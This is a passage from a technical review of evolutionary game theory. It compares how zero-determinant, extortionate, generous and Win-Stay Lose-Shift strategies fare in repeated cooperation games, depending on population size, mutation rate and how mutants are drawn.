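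Pinheiro and colleagues then use this distribution to calculate, for each bit, the share of time that the population spends at rules where that bit is 1. Without selection, this share is 50 per cent. They call a bit dominant if it has the same value at least three quarters of the time, and they find All-or-None in the pattern of the dominant bits.

Such a pattern can appear even if nobody uses the rule it describes. With five players, six bits describe the responses. Suppose a population divides its time equally among six rules, each differing from All-or-None in a different bit. Every bit then agrees with All-or-None five sixths of the time, so all six bits are dominant and together describe All-or-None, even though the population never plays it. Pinheiro and colleagues guard against this by also examining the time spent at whole rules. Over a wide range of parameters, the population spends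 the most time at All-or-None or a slight variation on it.

A more serious limitation is that the list excludes Tit-for-Tat and generous ZD strategies. Its rules depend only on the total number of contributors, including the player, so a cooperator with j cooperating co-players must respond in the same way as a defector with j + 1. Tit-for-Tat treats those two situations differently. Generous ZD strategies need intermediate probabilities, which the list doesn't allow. The only ZD strategies on the list are ALLC and ALLD. The method can therefore show that All-or-None does well among rules of this kind, but not whether it would do better than generous ZD strategies.

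*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* by García and Traulsen (2025) explains why omissions like this matter. If a model contains only ALLC, ALLD and Tit-for-Tat, two of its three strategies are cooperative, which favours cooperation even before selection acts. Adding the other rules that use the same information lowers the level of cooperation. Even a strategy that ends up rare can affect the result, because populations may pass through it on the way to another. García and Traulsen recommend checking results against a complete set of strategies of equal complexity. The list in Pinheiro and colleagues is complete for players who see only the total, but players who can also tell their own action from the others' have many more possible strategies.

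### How many mutants a resident withstands

Chen and colleagues start with a population in which everyone uses the exact strategy of interest, so they don't need to define a neighbourhood of similar strategies. They introduce random memory-one mutants one at a time and count how many are needed before one takes over. Without selection, the average is N, the population size, so a strategy that withstands more than N mutants resists invasion better than chance. In a second test, the strategy is the mutant and faces 100,000 random resident strategies. Selection favours it as an invader if its average fixation probability is above 1/N.

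The simulations can run these tests in groups of ten because they treat outcomes as the same state when the same number of players of each strategy cooperate. When only two strategies are present, it doesn't matter which users of a strategy cooperated. This reduces the Markov chain for ten players from 1,024 states to at most 60.

The expected number of mutants needed to replace a resident is 1 divided by the average fixation probability of a random mutant, so it does not show how much that probability varies between mutants. Suppose that, in a population of 100, one mutant in a hundred is certain to take over and the other 99 have no chance. Replacing the resident then takes 100 mutants on average, the same as if every mutant were neutral. The count also does not show whether the successful mutant maintains cooperation or ends it.

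The share of time that a population would spend at a strategy depends on how long the strategy lasts and how often it arises and takes over. The two tests together do not give this share, because the strategy would have to replace residents that selection has left in place, and these are harder to beat than most random residents.

### How the mutants are drawn

All these results depend on the distribution from which mutants are drawn. If a mutant's four probabilities are drawn uniformly, one mutant in 10,000 has all four within 0.1 of those of WSLS. If mutants are drawn with equal probability from the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules for two players, one in sixteen is WSLS. Under the boundary-biased mutation that Nowak uses, one in 81 is WSLS up to a very small error rate. The neutral baseline for a region of strategies is therefore the share of mutants that fall in it, which equals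 the region's volume only if the draws are uniform.

The choice also affects neutral drift. Without errors, a mutant in a fully cooperative population is exactly neutral only if it always cooperates after full cooperation. Uniform draws never produce such a mutant, so a population can get close to ALLC only through mutants that are slightly better or worse than the residents. Baek and colleagues find that near-copies of WSLS can invade it because selection barely opposes them, and that ALLD can invade some of these near-copies more easily than it can invade WSLS. There are no near-copies when mutants are drawn from a list of deterministic rules.

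Baek and colleagues also examined the limit of weak selection, where one can calculate how strongly selection favours a single strategy without defining a neighbourhood around it. At intermediate costs, the most favoured strategy in the two-player game is (0, 1; 0, 0), which cooperates only after being exploited. ALLD can invade it easily, so it is not evolutionarily robust, but a mutant drawn uniformly is never exactly ALLD. Against almost all the mutants that do arise, the strategy behaves like ALLD, while it sometimes cooperates with copies of itself. They conclude that one can't properly judge robustness without knowing how mutants arise. LaPorte and Nowak formalise the same idea by calling a strategy "stable with probability 1" if a random mutant is certain to earn less against it than the strategy earns against itself.

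When mutations are frequent, many strategies are present at once, so a simulation can't track the position of a single resident. Nowak instead tracks the population's average payoff, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. A population enters the cooperative state when this average rises above 0.9 and leaves it only when the average falls below 0.7, so small fluctuations don't count as changes of state. This method measures how long cooperation lasts, but doesn't identify which strategies sustain it.

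### Different games under the same name

Studies that vary population or group size differ in what they hold constant. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund keep the selection strength β at 100 for every population size. Stewart and Plotkin keep Nβ at 100, where N is the population size, so β is 1 in a population of 100 and 0.1 in one of 1,000. If a role model earns 0.01 more than the person comparing payoffs, that person copies the role model with a probability of 73 per cent at β = 100 and barely above 50 per cent at β = 1.

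For groups, the important choice is the multiplication factor r. Hilbe and colleagues keep it at 2.4, while Chen and colleagues set it to 0.75n and Pinheiro and colleagues to 0.85n. With c = 1, each cell of the table gives the net cost of contributing, followed by each player's payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Group size n | r = 2.4 | r = 0.75n | r = 0.85n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 and 1.40 | 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.15 and 1.55 |
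| 5 | 0.52 and 1.40 | 0.25 and 2.75 | 0.15 and 3.25 |
| 7 | 0.66 and 1.40 | 0.25 and 4.25 | 0.15 and 4.95 |

At a fixed r, only the cost rises with group size. If r grows in proportion to n, only the reward rises, and selection at a fixed β is also stronger in larger groups.

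## Evolution in the two-player game when mutations are rare

The title of Press and Dyson's paper refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", by which they meant a single co-player who gradually improves their own strategy while the extortioner's stays fixed. In a population, players also copy extortioners who do well, so extortioners meet one another more and more often and earn nothing when they do. Several papers written in 2012 and 2013 examined how ZD strategies fare under these conditions. Their results look contradictory, mainly because they examined different ZD strategies.

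### Winning matches and dying out

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) uses the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its main example is the equalizer (0.99, 0.97; 0.02, 0.01), which fixes every co-player's payoff at 2. In a direct match with Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS), the equalizer gets 2.45 and WSLS gets 2.

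However, the equalizer also limits copies of itself to a payoff of 2. In a population of equalizers and WSLS players, everyone therefore earns 2 against an equalizer, while against a WSLS player, WSLS earns 3 and the equalizer earns 2.45. WSLS thus has the higher average payoff in every mixture. ALLD also does better than the equalizer, because defectors earn 1 against each other while the equalizer earns 0.75 against them.

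Adami and Hintze checked the argument by testing the equalizer against WSLS. In the replicator equation, which models an infinite population where strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, the equalizer died out even when it started with 90 per cent of the population. It also died out in simulations with 1,024 individuals, averaged over 40 runs, from starting shares of 40 and 60 per cent.

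The equalizer does beat some cooperative strategies. Against (0.935, 0.229; 0.266, 0.42), a very forgiving strategy, it earns 2.125, slightly more than the 2.11 that two forgiving players earn together. Without mutation, it would therefore take over. But when each probability had a 1 per cent chance of mutating, populations that began with the equalizer evolved into the forgiving strategy within about 500 generations. Adami and Hintze attribute this to the equalizer's own mutants. These are usually no longer ZD strategies, and the equalizer generally does badly against the ones that defect. (With this much mutation, the result falls outside the rare-mutation limit.)

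Extortioners are even less stable than equalizers because they earn only the mutual-defection payoff when they play one another. ZD players could avoid this problem by recognising and cooperating with one another. Adami and Hintze calculate that an equalizer with this ability would displace ALLD once it made up more than 20 per cent of the population. If the rivals also had this ability, the required share would rise to 69 per cent.

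### Extortion as a way out of defection

In their 2012 study of extortion, Hilbe and colleagues agreed that extortion does not last in large populations, but they found a use for it. They matched an extortioner with a factor of 2 against four well-known strategies in the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1. The payoffs are as follows, assuming very rare errors:

| Co-player | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Co-player's payoff against its own kind |
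|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WSLS | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2 |
| ALLC | 2.29 | 1.14 | 2 |

The extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but WSLS and ALLC can each invade a population of extortioners. Extortioners earn nothing against each other, while a rare WSLS player earns 0.42 against them and a rare ALLC player earns 1.14. WSLS then takes over the population, whereas ALLC ends up coexisting with the extortioners, who make up a fifth of the population. No Nash equilibrium among the five strategies includes the extortioner.

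ALLD is the exception, since defectors and extortioners earn the same in every mixture. Extortioners can therefore spread among defectors by neutral drift, which is important because WSLS has great difficulty invading defectors directly. If only ALLD and WSLS exist, the ratio of their fixation probabilities under pairwise comparison depends on the sum of the payoff differences (WSLS minus ALLD) over all mixed populations. With b = 3 and c = 1, this sum is −2 for any population size. At β = 1, the population therefore spends 88 per cent of its time at ALLD and 12 per cent at WSLS. Hilbe and colleagues also found that defectors dominated at every population size they tried.

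In a population of 100, a WSLS mutant takes over from defectors with a probability of about 6 in 100 million. An extortioner takes over with probability 1 in 100, and a WSLS mutant then replaces the extortioners with a probability of about 35 per cent. When extortion is a possible strategy, the population spends over 99.9 per cent of its time at WSLS, and extortioners remain rare. Tit-for-Tat can also provide this intermediate step between defectors and WSLS. Hilbe and colleagues call such strategies catalysts for cooperation. Adding ALLC as a fifth strategy made little difference in their calculations.

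They then allowed every memory-one strategy, drew 10 million random mutants and used very strong selection (β = 100). Only populations of up to about ten members spent more time near extortioners, equalizers and ZD strategies in general than chance would predict. In larger populations, the average strategy was closer to WSLS and average payoffs were higher. The pattern held for other benefits, costs and strengths of selection.

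Extortion succeeds in very small populations because outscoring an opponent matters more there. In a population of two, the players compare payoffs from the same match, so the winner is more likely to be copied. In larger populations, most of a player's payoff comes from matches against players other than the one it is compared with. If a lone WSLS player is among N − 1 extortioners with extortion factor χ, it earns w from every meeting. Each extortioner earns χw from the WSLS player and nothing from the other extortioners, an average of χw/(N − 1). The WSLS player earns more on average if N exceeds 1 + χ, which is 3 for the extortioner in the table.

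Extortioners can also prosper if they never play against each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each playing against its own 25 symbionts, and both sides evolved by frequent small mutations. Both sides ended up defecting when they evolved at the same speed. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they first gained by defecting, but the hosts eventually turned to extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. This is close to the situation Press and Dyson described, in which a stubborn player faces a quick learner. But if the extortioner also adapts quickly, it can earn even more by defecting outright once its opponent cooperates.

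### From extortion to generosity

Stewart and Plotkin showed that generous ZD strategies do very well. Adami and Hintze had not expected the rest of the ZD family, which includes these strategies, to change their conclusion, because its members tend to let the co-player earn more.

The first simulations allowed only ZD strategies. Each of 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players began with an extortionate strategy whose slope was drawn at random between 0 and 1. Mutants had a baseline close to the resident's, while their slope s and convergence factor φ could take any feasible value. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, the average baseline rose from 0, the payoff of mutual defection, towards 2, the payoff of full cooperation. Populations that began with negative slopes also evolved to be generous.

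For example, when an extortioner with slope 0.5 meets a generous player with slope 0.8, the extortioner earns 0.67 and the generous player 0.33. But extortioners earn 0 against each other, while generous players earn 2. A lone generous mutant among extortioners therefore earns 0.33, while the extortioners average less than 0.01, and the generous strategy's lead grows as it spreads. In a population of 100 with β = 1, the mutant's strategy takes over with a probability of about 29 per cent. A lone extortioner has practically no chance of taking over a generous population.

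Akin proved a related result for infinite populations. If all the ZD strategies have positive slopes, the one with the highest baseline takes over from any starting mixture that includes it, and if all the slopes are negative, the one with the lowest baseline does. When a strategy with a positive slope meets one with a negative slope and a lower baseline, the outcome depends on which is more common at the start. Akin also considered players who reproduce according to how far they outscore their co-players. The lowest baseline then wins whatever the slopes, so the success of generosity depends on selection acting on absolute payoffs.

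Next, Stewart and Plotkin allowed all memory-one strategies in the simulation, again with b = 3 and c = 1. They kept Nβ at 100 and ran each simulation until 10 million mutants had taken over the population. Except in very small populations, selection strongly favoured the robust generous ZD strategies but disfavoured extortioners and ZD strategies as a whole. Large populations spent more than 100 times longer near the robust generous ZD strategies than expected by chance.

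The two simulation studies' findings are therefore compatible. Hilbe and colleagues had measured the whole ZD family and two of its unsuccessful branches, and had said in their discussion that generous strategies, which they call "compliant", do as well as WSLS.

Stewart and Plotkin attribute this success partly to moderation. The robust strategies have slopes above about one half, so they retaliate enough that defecting lowers a co-player's payoff. They also limit how much a co-player can outscore them. A permanent defector outscores a generous player with slope 0.8 by only 0.42 per round, but outscores a WSLS player by 2.

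This difference affects how easily each strategy can invade a population of defectors. WSLS must reach half of a large population before it does better than ALLD, whereas the generous strategy needs only about 6 per cent. In a population of 100 with β = 1, a single generous mutant replaces ALLD with a probability of about 4 per cent, four times the neutral value, so generous players can invade without extortioners invading first. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, most generous strategies could replace almost any other memory-one strategy at an above-neutral rate, while the success of WSLS depended much more on the resident strategy.

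### Good strategies

WSLS and the generous ZD strategies both belong to a larger set that Akin calls "good". A good strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and a co-player can earn b − c against it only if the good player earns b − c too. This definition is slightly stricter than Nash equilibrium. Generous Tit-for-Tat, for example, is a Nash equilibrium but is not good, because a co-player can lower the Generous Tit-for-Tat player's payoff without lowering their own.

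In the donation game, a memory-one strategy with p(CC) = 1 is good if and only if

c × p(DC) < b × (1 − p(CD)) and c × p(DD) < (b − c) × (1 − p(CD)).

The formula excludes the rule "repeat your last action", which is not good. Both conditions compare the co-player's gain from a defection with the loss from the retaliation it may provoke. A co-player who defects against a cooperator gains c. The player then starts defecting with probability 1 − p(CD). If the co-player cooperates during the retaliation, the retaliation lasts 1/p(DC) rounds on average, and the co-player loses b per round compared with mutual cooperation. If the co-player defects as well, the retaliation lasts 1/p(DD) rounds on average, and the co-player loses b − c per round. The strategy is good if the expected loss exceeds c in both cases.

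Suppose a strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation but is not good. Akin shows that at least one of two opponents, ALLD or a player who defects only after mutual cooperation, will earn b − c or more against it while the strategy earns less.

For WSLS, the first condition always holds and the second is b > 2c. Tit-for-Tat and Grim are also good. Unlike the generous ZD strategies, WSLS and Grim can earn more than b − c by exploiting a co-player.

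With b = 3 and c = 1, about 71 per cent of the strategies with p(CC) = 1 satisfy both conditions. Many different strategies can therefore keep a fully cooperative population stable against a lone deviator.

A good strategy is not guaranteed to succeed in a population, however. Akin proves that a good strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rival always cooperates after mutual cooperation. ALLD is also stable if every rival sometimes cooperates after mutual defection. The theorems do not determine which of these stable states a population will reach, or what happens once several good strategies are present.

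### Generous strategies and Win-Stay Lose-Shift

Stewart and Plotkin extended the definition of slope to all strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation, by adding a term that measures how far a strategy departs from the ZD form. They call such a strategy generous if its slope is positive. Every good strategy that is robust under weak selection is generous. WSLS is good, but its slope is −c/b, so it is neither generous nor robust.

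With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, weak selection favours the mutant (0, 0.95; 0, 0.1) over WSLS. This mutant never cooperates after mutual cooperation and seldom after mutual defection, but it usually continues to cooperate after a co-player exploits it. Two such players typically settle into a long spell in which one cooperates and the other defects, and they average 0.79 each. Against WSLS, the mutant earns 1.52 and WSLS earns −0.38. In the robustness condition for large populations, the mutant's side, π(M,M) + 2π(M,R), is 3.83, and the residents' side, π(R,M) + 2π(R,R), is 3.62. Selection therefore favours the mutant's takeover, even though it lowers the average payoff from 2 to 0.79.

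Stronger selection makes this takeover much harder, because the mutant earns less than the residents until it reaches 29 per cent of the population. At β = 1 in a population of 100, it succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a neutral mutant. Stewart and Plotkin report that some strategies can displace WSLS even under strong selection. When they measured the time the population spent near individual good strategies, virtually all of the most favoured ones were generous, but those near WSLS were also strongly favoured, even though WSLS is not robust.

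WSLS players also lose less from each mistake than generous ZD players do. Akin calculates that two generous ZD players who always cooperate after the co-player cooperates take 1/p(CD) rounds on average to recover from one mistaken defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 3.5 rounds at a slope of 0.5 and 9.5 rounds at 0.8, counting the round of the mistake. In each of these rounds, the players earn an average of 1 less each than under mutual cooperation. Two WSLS players recover in two rounds and lose an average of 3 each over those rounds. At these payoffs, every generous ZD strategy that is robust in a large population loses more per mistake than WSLS does.

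When errors are very rare, the two strategies cooperate with each other almost all the time, so neither has an advantage in a direct contest. Which one does better then depends on the other strategies available. The next table shows the share of time that a population of 100 spends at each strategy in the rare-mutation limit, with b = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and very rare errors. The generous strategy has a slope of 0.8, and all strategies arise equally often.

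| Strategies available | WSLS | Generous ZD | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS, ALLC, ALLD | 12% | – | below 0.1% | 88% |
| Generous ZD, ALLC, ALLD | – | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| All four | 55% | 39% | 0.4% | 5% |

The generous strategy does well without WSLS because it can replace defectors, but ALLC keeps drifting in and letting them return. WSLS keeps ALLC out, but it can hardly ever replace defectors when the generous strategy is absent. When both are present, generous players replace the defectors and then often give way to WSLS, either directly by drift or after ALLC has spread. WSLS is then the most common strategy, but it depends on generous players to replace the defectors first. It would not have needed them if the list of strategies had included an extortioner or Tit-for-Tat.

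Stewart and Plotkin ran similar contests among classic strategies in populations of 2 to 1,000. Defectors did best in very small populations, but WSLS and generous ZD strategies soon dominated as population size increased. Which of the two did better depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies in the contest. When mutations were fairly frequent, generous ZD strategies were particularly successful and could dominate even WSLS.

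### When mutants resemble the residents

In all these simulations of the full memory-one space, mutants can differ completely from the residents. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, instead used adaptive dynamics, in which a population changes only in small steps. With a benefit ten times the cost, they followed the path from each of 6,561 evenly spaced starting strategies until one of the strategy's four probabilities reached 0 or 1.

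| Where the path ended | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation, p(CC) = 1 | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection, p(DD) = 0 | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 | 45% |
| At an equalizer | 387 | 6% |

Even though cooperating reduced a player's payoff so little, fewer than a third of the paths led to full cooperation. At 4,677 of the starting points, the first small step made the population less cooperative. The shares are fractions of an evenly spaced grid of starting points, not of the time a population would spend in each state, so they are not directly comparable with the results for random mutants.

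Equalizers appear in the table because they are the only resting points in the interior of the strategy space. Every mutant earns the same payoff against an equalizer, so no small change in strategy would increase a mutant's payoff.

When mutations are small, a strategy can also sustain cooperation without being a Nash equilibrium. For example, if b = 3 and c = 1, a population might use (1, 0.7; 0, 0.8). This strategy is not a Nash equilibrium, because a permanent defector would earn 2.18, more than the 2 that residents earn from one another. But a mutant that differs from the residents only by occasionally defecting after mutual cooperation earns less than they do. It can exploit the residents for a while, but because it is just as forgiving as they are, they may exploit it in turn before cooperation resumes. LaPorte and colleagues conclude that more strategies can maintain cooperation when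 offspring resemble their parents.

In their analysis, selection does not favour either generous ZD strategies or WSLS over the other. Once p(CC) reaches 1, everyone earns b − c and selection no longer acts on the other three probabilities. Which fully cooperative strategy a population reaches therefore depends on its initial strategy.

The path to that point does depend on how the population's strategy relates to the ZD family. LaPorte and colleagues call a strategy a counting strategy if it depends only on how many players cooperated, so that p(CD) = p(DC). WSLS, Grim, ALLC and ALLD are all counting strategies, and a population that starts with a counting strategy always uses one. Other populations approach the counting strategies while p(CC) + p(DD) exceeds p(CD) + p(DC), and move away from them while the first sum is smaller. When the two sums are equal, the population is using a ZD strategy,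 and its distance from the counting strategies is momentarily constant.

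## Population size and mutation rate in the two-player game

Most of the simulations so far assume rare mutations. This saves a lot of computing time but rules out mixed populations, where cooperation breaks down differently. Without errors, unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can drift into a population of reciprocators only while nobody defects, because only then do both earn the same. If mutation keeps supplying a few defectors, reciprocators lose less to them than ALLC players do.

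Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, cite experiments suggesting that people try new behaviour far more often than the rare-mutation approximation assumes. They therefore simulated the donation game over a wide range of mutation rates.

### How a few defectors protect reciprocators

Their simplest model has three strategies: ALLD, ALLC and a generous strategy that always cooperates after the co-player cooperates and cooperates with probability q after the co-player defects. With b = 1, c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the payoffs are:

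| Player | Against ALLD | Against generous | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Generous | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ALLC | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The generous strategy here is also a generous ZD strategy, with a slope of 0.54. In general, the slope is (b − c − qb)/(b − c + qc), which lies between 0 and 1 whenever q is between 0 and 1 − c/b.

In the rare-mutation limit, a population of 100 with β = 10 spends about 99.95 per cent of its time at ALLD. If we leave ALLC out of the model, the population spends practically all its time at the generous strategy instead. Defectors hardly ever replace generous players unless ALLC has first spread by drift.

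A larger population does not by itself promote cooperation. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that, with these three strategies and rare mutations, the share of time the population spends at ALLD approaches 100 per cent as N grows. They also replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, so two thirds of the mutants were defectors. Cooperation then prevailed at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

Suppose mutation keeps one defector in the population of 100. Each generous player loses 0.07 to that defector, and each ALLC player loses 0.7. This difference lowers an ALLC mutant's chance of replacing the generous players from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000.

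Frequent mutation also helps generous players to displace defectors. In this example, they do better than defectors once they make up about 26 per cent of the population. The descendants of a single mutant seldom reach that share, but a steady supply of new generous mutants makes reaching it more likely. With mutation rates between about 0.025 and 0.06, the simulated population consisted mostly of generous players and cooperated about 90 per cent of the time. At rates of 0.004 or less, practically everyone defected.

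### From rare to frequent mutation

In their main simulations, Tkadlec and colleagues allowed every reactive strategy and drew mutants uniformly. Every player met every other player and could change strategy in each generation. Populations had up to 200 members, β was 10, and the simulations ran for at least a billion updates.

When mutations are rare, cooperation depends on low costs. Baek and colleagues calculated how much time a population of 100 spends at each of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules. At a low cost, it spent 26 per cent of its time at Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS) and 11 per cent at ALLD. Once the cost exceeded half the benefit, the shares were 8 and 27 per cent. Tkadlec and colleagues likewise found that, with rare mutations, reactive strategies cooperated little when the cost was more than half the benefit. At a mutation rate of μ = 0.01, however, populations of 100 and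 200 cooperated at high rates even when the cost was that high.

If every player picks a random reactive strategy in each generation (μ = 1), the cooperation rate is exactly one half. As μ falls, cooperation first drops to nearly zero, then rises steeply around μ = 0.1, peaks near 0.01 and drops again towards 0.0001. Tkadlec and colleagues call the first drop the valley and the later peak the hump. The three-strategy model explains the valley. In an equal mixture of the three strategies, ALLD earns 0.37 on average, the generous strategy 0.18 and ALLC −0.03. A little selection therefore favours defectors, while generous players benefit only when selection is strong enough to remove most of the ALLC players whom defectors exploit.

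The simulated populations mostly used two kinds of strategy. Defectors never cooperated after a defection and seldom did after cooperation. Generous players always cooperated after cooperation and forgave defections with a probability of up to 1 − c/b. These are the reactive generous ZD strategies, which range from Tit-for-Tat to Generous Tit-for-Tat. At c/b = 0.5, defectors were more common at a mutation rate of μ = 0.0001, while generous players were more common at higher rates up to 0.1.

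Tkadlec and colleagues found the same valley and hump with memory-one strategies and with the 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies. In a population of 100, the best mutation rates for memory-one strategies were slightly higher, at 0.03 to 0.05 instead of 0.01 to 0.03.

Variation that could not be inherited also increased cooperation, though usually by less than heritable variation did. In these simulations, players sometimes used a random strategy in a game instead of their own, and nobody could copy it. In the three-strategy model, such variation could replace mutation at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.6, but at 0.7 it never raised cooperation above one half. This supports the explanation that diversity protects reciprocators against drift, because the random behaviour changes what players earn without adding strategies for others to imitate.

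### Larger populations and boundary-biased mutation

These simulations were limited to small populations because every player met every other player. Nowak instead lets each player choose one co-player at random per generation, and both add the average payoff from their repeated game to their totals. Some players are chosen more often than others, so they play more games. With this method, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the population size N, so Nowak could simulate populations of up to 100,000.

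In Nowak's model, raising the number of chosen co-players from 1 to 100 made almost no difference to cooperation. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), by contrast, players cooperate less when they update on a limited memory of payoffs than when they use expected payoffs. Each game in Nowak's model lasts infinitely many rounds, so a player's payoff depends on whom they meet but not on luck in a particular round.

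Nowak also changed how mutants arise. Each of a mutant's cooperation probabilities is set to 0.0001 a third of the time, to 0.9999 a third of the time, and otherwise drawn uniformly from the values in between. This boundary-biased mutation makes strategies that almost never defect after mutual cooperation much more likely to arise.

Such precision matters when the cost of cooperation is high relative to its benefit. Two reactive players who cooperate with probability p after cooperation and q after defection have a cooperation rate of q/(1 − p + q). At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95, a generous strategy with a slope of 0.5 has q = 0.017. Two such players cooperate 99.4 per cent of the time if p is 0.9999, but only 63 per cent of the time if p is 0.99. If p is drawn uniformly, it exceeds 0.999 in one mutant in a thousand on average. With uniform mutation, Nowak's populations reached maximum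 payoff in few games.

Other departures from uniform mutation have had the opposite effect. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) limited which strategies could arise from which others and found less cooperation than under uniform mutation. Nowak's results therefore depend partly on an assumption about how people come up with new strategies.

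The simulations cover other games besides the donation game. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets u and the defector gets 1 + v. Nowak varied u and v from −8 to 8, which gave 289 games of four types. The table shows the results for N = 1,000, μ = 0.01 and β = 10.

| Game | Best choice in a single round | Memory-one strategies | Memory-two strategies |
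|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (u < 0, v > 0) | Defect | Maximum payoff in all | Maximum payoff |
| Stag Hunt (u < 0, v < 0) | Do the same as the co-player | Maximum payoff in all | Maximum payoff |
| Harmony (u > 0, v < 0) | Cooperate | Maximum payoff in all | Maximum payoff |
| Snowdrift (u > 0, v > 0) | Do the opposite of the co-player | Below maximum in most | Maximum payoff |

At N = 100 and μ = 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many Prisoner's Dilemmas, especially the donation games (where u + v = 0). Raising μ to 0.01 helped, but payoffs improved much more when N was also raised to 1,000.

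Nowak then raised the cost-to-benefit ratio further. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation stayed high at ratios up to 0.997 and collapsed at 0.998. The population size needed for cooperation depends on the cost. With β = 10 and ten mutants per generation, cooperation at a ratio of 0.99 failed completely in populations below about 2,500 but reached about 91 per cent in a population of 100,000.

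Very strong selection reduced cooperation. At β = 10,000 and a ratio of 0.95, a population of 100 spent at most about 15 per cent of its time in the cooperative state, because it could rarely escape defection by chance. The main results were nearly the same when each game had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending after every round instead of continuing forever, and similar when players changed strategy one at a time instead of simultaneously.

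### How long cooperation and defection last

At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95, populations switch between long periods of cooperation and long periods of defection. With β = 10 and very rare mutations, defection lasts about 270,000 generations on average in a population of 100 and 80,000 in a population of 1,000. At mutation rates near μ = 0.005, it lasts only a few hundred generations. Defection ends when mutants similar to Tit-for-Tat appear and form a small cluster. They forgive so little that they can do better than defectors while making up less than 1 per cent of the population, so the length of defection depends mainly on how long they take to arise.

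The effect of the mutation rate μ on the length of cooperative periods depends on population size. In a population of 100, cooperative periods become steadily shorter as μ rises. In a population of 1,000, they last about 20,000 generations when mutations are very rare and about 50,000 near μ = 0.0003, then become shorter at high rates. In a population of 500, they first shorten as μ rises and then recover to about 15,000 generations, slightly less than at the lowest mutation rates.

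Nowak attributes the difference to drift. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators gradually become too lenient, and a diverse mixture of strategies slows this down in a large population. Small populations probably benefit less because they get fewer mutants at the same μ. At μ = 0.01, a population of 100 has no new mutants in 37 per cent of generations, while this practically never happens in a population of 1,000.

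Within the large population, though, cooperation increases mostly because the population escapes defection faster. Defective periods become more than a hundred times shorter, while cooperative periods become at most 2.5 times longer. Protection against drift matters because it sustains cooperation at mutation rates high enough to end defection quickly. With β = 100, the population of 1,000 spends over 90 per cent of its time in the cooperative state for mutation rates between 0.0003 and 0.04, above which mutation overwhelms selection.

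### Which strategies sustain cooperation

A high cooperation rate does not prove that reciprocity caused it. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* identifies conditions under which mutation raises cooperation through players who exploit others' willingness to cooperate, without genuine reciprocity. Nowak calls the memory-one players in the cooperative state "reciprocators" but does not list their strategies. Their generosity is therefore an inference, though several findings support it.

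WSLS is an unlikely candidate. At b = 1 and c = 0.95, a permanent defector earns 0.5 per round against WSLS players, ten times what WSLS players earn against each other. In the other Prisoner's Dilemmas, a defector averages (1 + v)/2 against WSLS, so WSLS is an equilibrium only if v is at most 1. Since u and v took whole-number values, v is at or above this limit in every Prisoner's Dilemma among the 289 games.

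At a ratio of 0.95, Akin's conditions for a good strategy allow players who always cooperate after the co-player cooperates to forgive a defection with a probability of at most about 5 per cent. The reactive strategies in this range are generous ZD strategies, and the others are close to the ZD form. About one in 1,500 boundary-biased mutants almost always cooperates after cooperation and forgives within this range, excluding those that forgive an exploiter with only the minimum probability of 0.0001. One such mutant arises about every 150 generations with N = 1,000 and μ = 0.01, but only about every 150,000 generations with N = 100 and μ = 0.0001.

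Nowak also ran simulations in which every probability had to be 0.0001 or 0.9999. The 16 available memory-one rules included WSLS and Tit-for-Tat, but no strategy that forgives occasionally. These populations did not reach the maximum payoff in any Prisoner's Dilemma. This suggests that populations need intermediate probabilities to reach it, but the result is weak evidence about WSLS at lower costs, where WSLS would have been stable.

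Further support comes from a simpler model by LaPorte, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas*. A random challenger meets a single resident strategy, and a fixed rule decides which one stays, based on their payoffs against each other and against themselves. One rule keeps whichever strategy earns more against itself, and another also counts what each earns against the other. The paper's supplement proves that, for a broad class of these rules, Tit-for-Tat with a tiny amount of forgiveness is stable in every game where full cooperation pays best. A random challenger's chance of replacing it approaches zero as the forgiveness does. The proof does not rule out other stable strategies, and it does not apply directly to a mixed population.

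Diversity protects generous players, but this matters less for WSLS, which already keeps ALLC out. WSLS players also lose more than generous players when there is a constant supply of defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, a WSLS player loses 0.5 per round against a permanent defector, while a reactive generous player with a slope of 0.8 loses about 0.11. This fits Stewart and Plotkin's finding that generous ZD strategies did particularly well when mutations were fairly frequent.

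But WSLS players can also exploit lenient mutants, so these losses do not show which strategy would do better overall. Nowak's donation games all have cost-to-benefit ratios of at least one half, and Tkadlec and colleagues map the strategies in use among reactive players only, which excludes WSLS. So neither study shows which strategy would prevail in a large, diverse population when the cost-to-benefit ratio is low enough for both to be stable.

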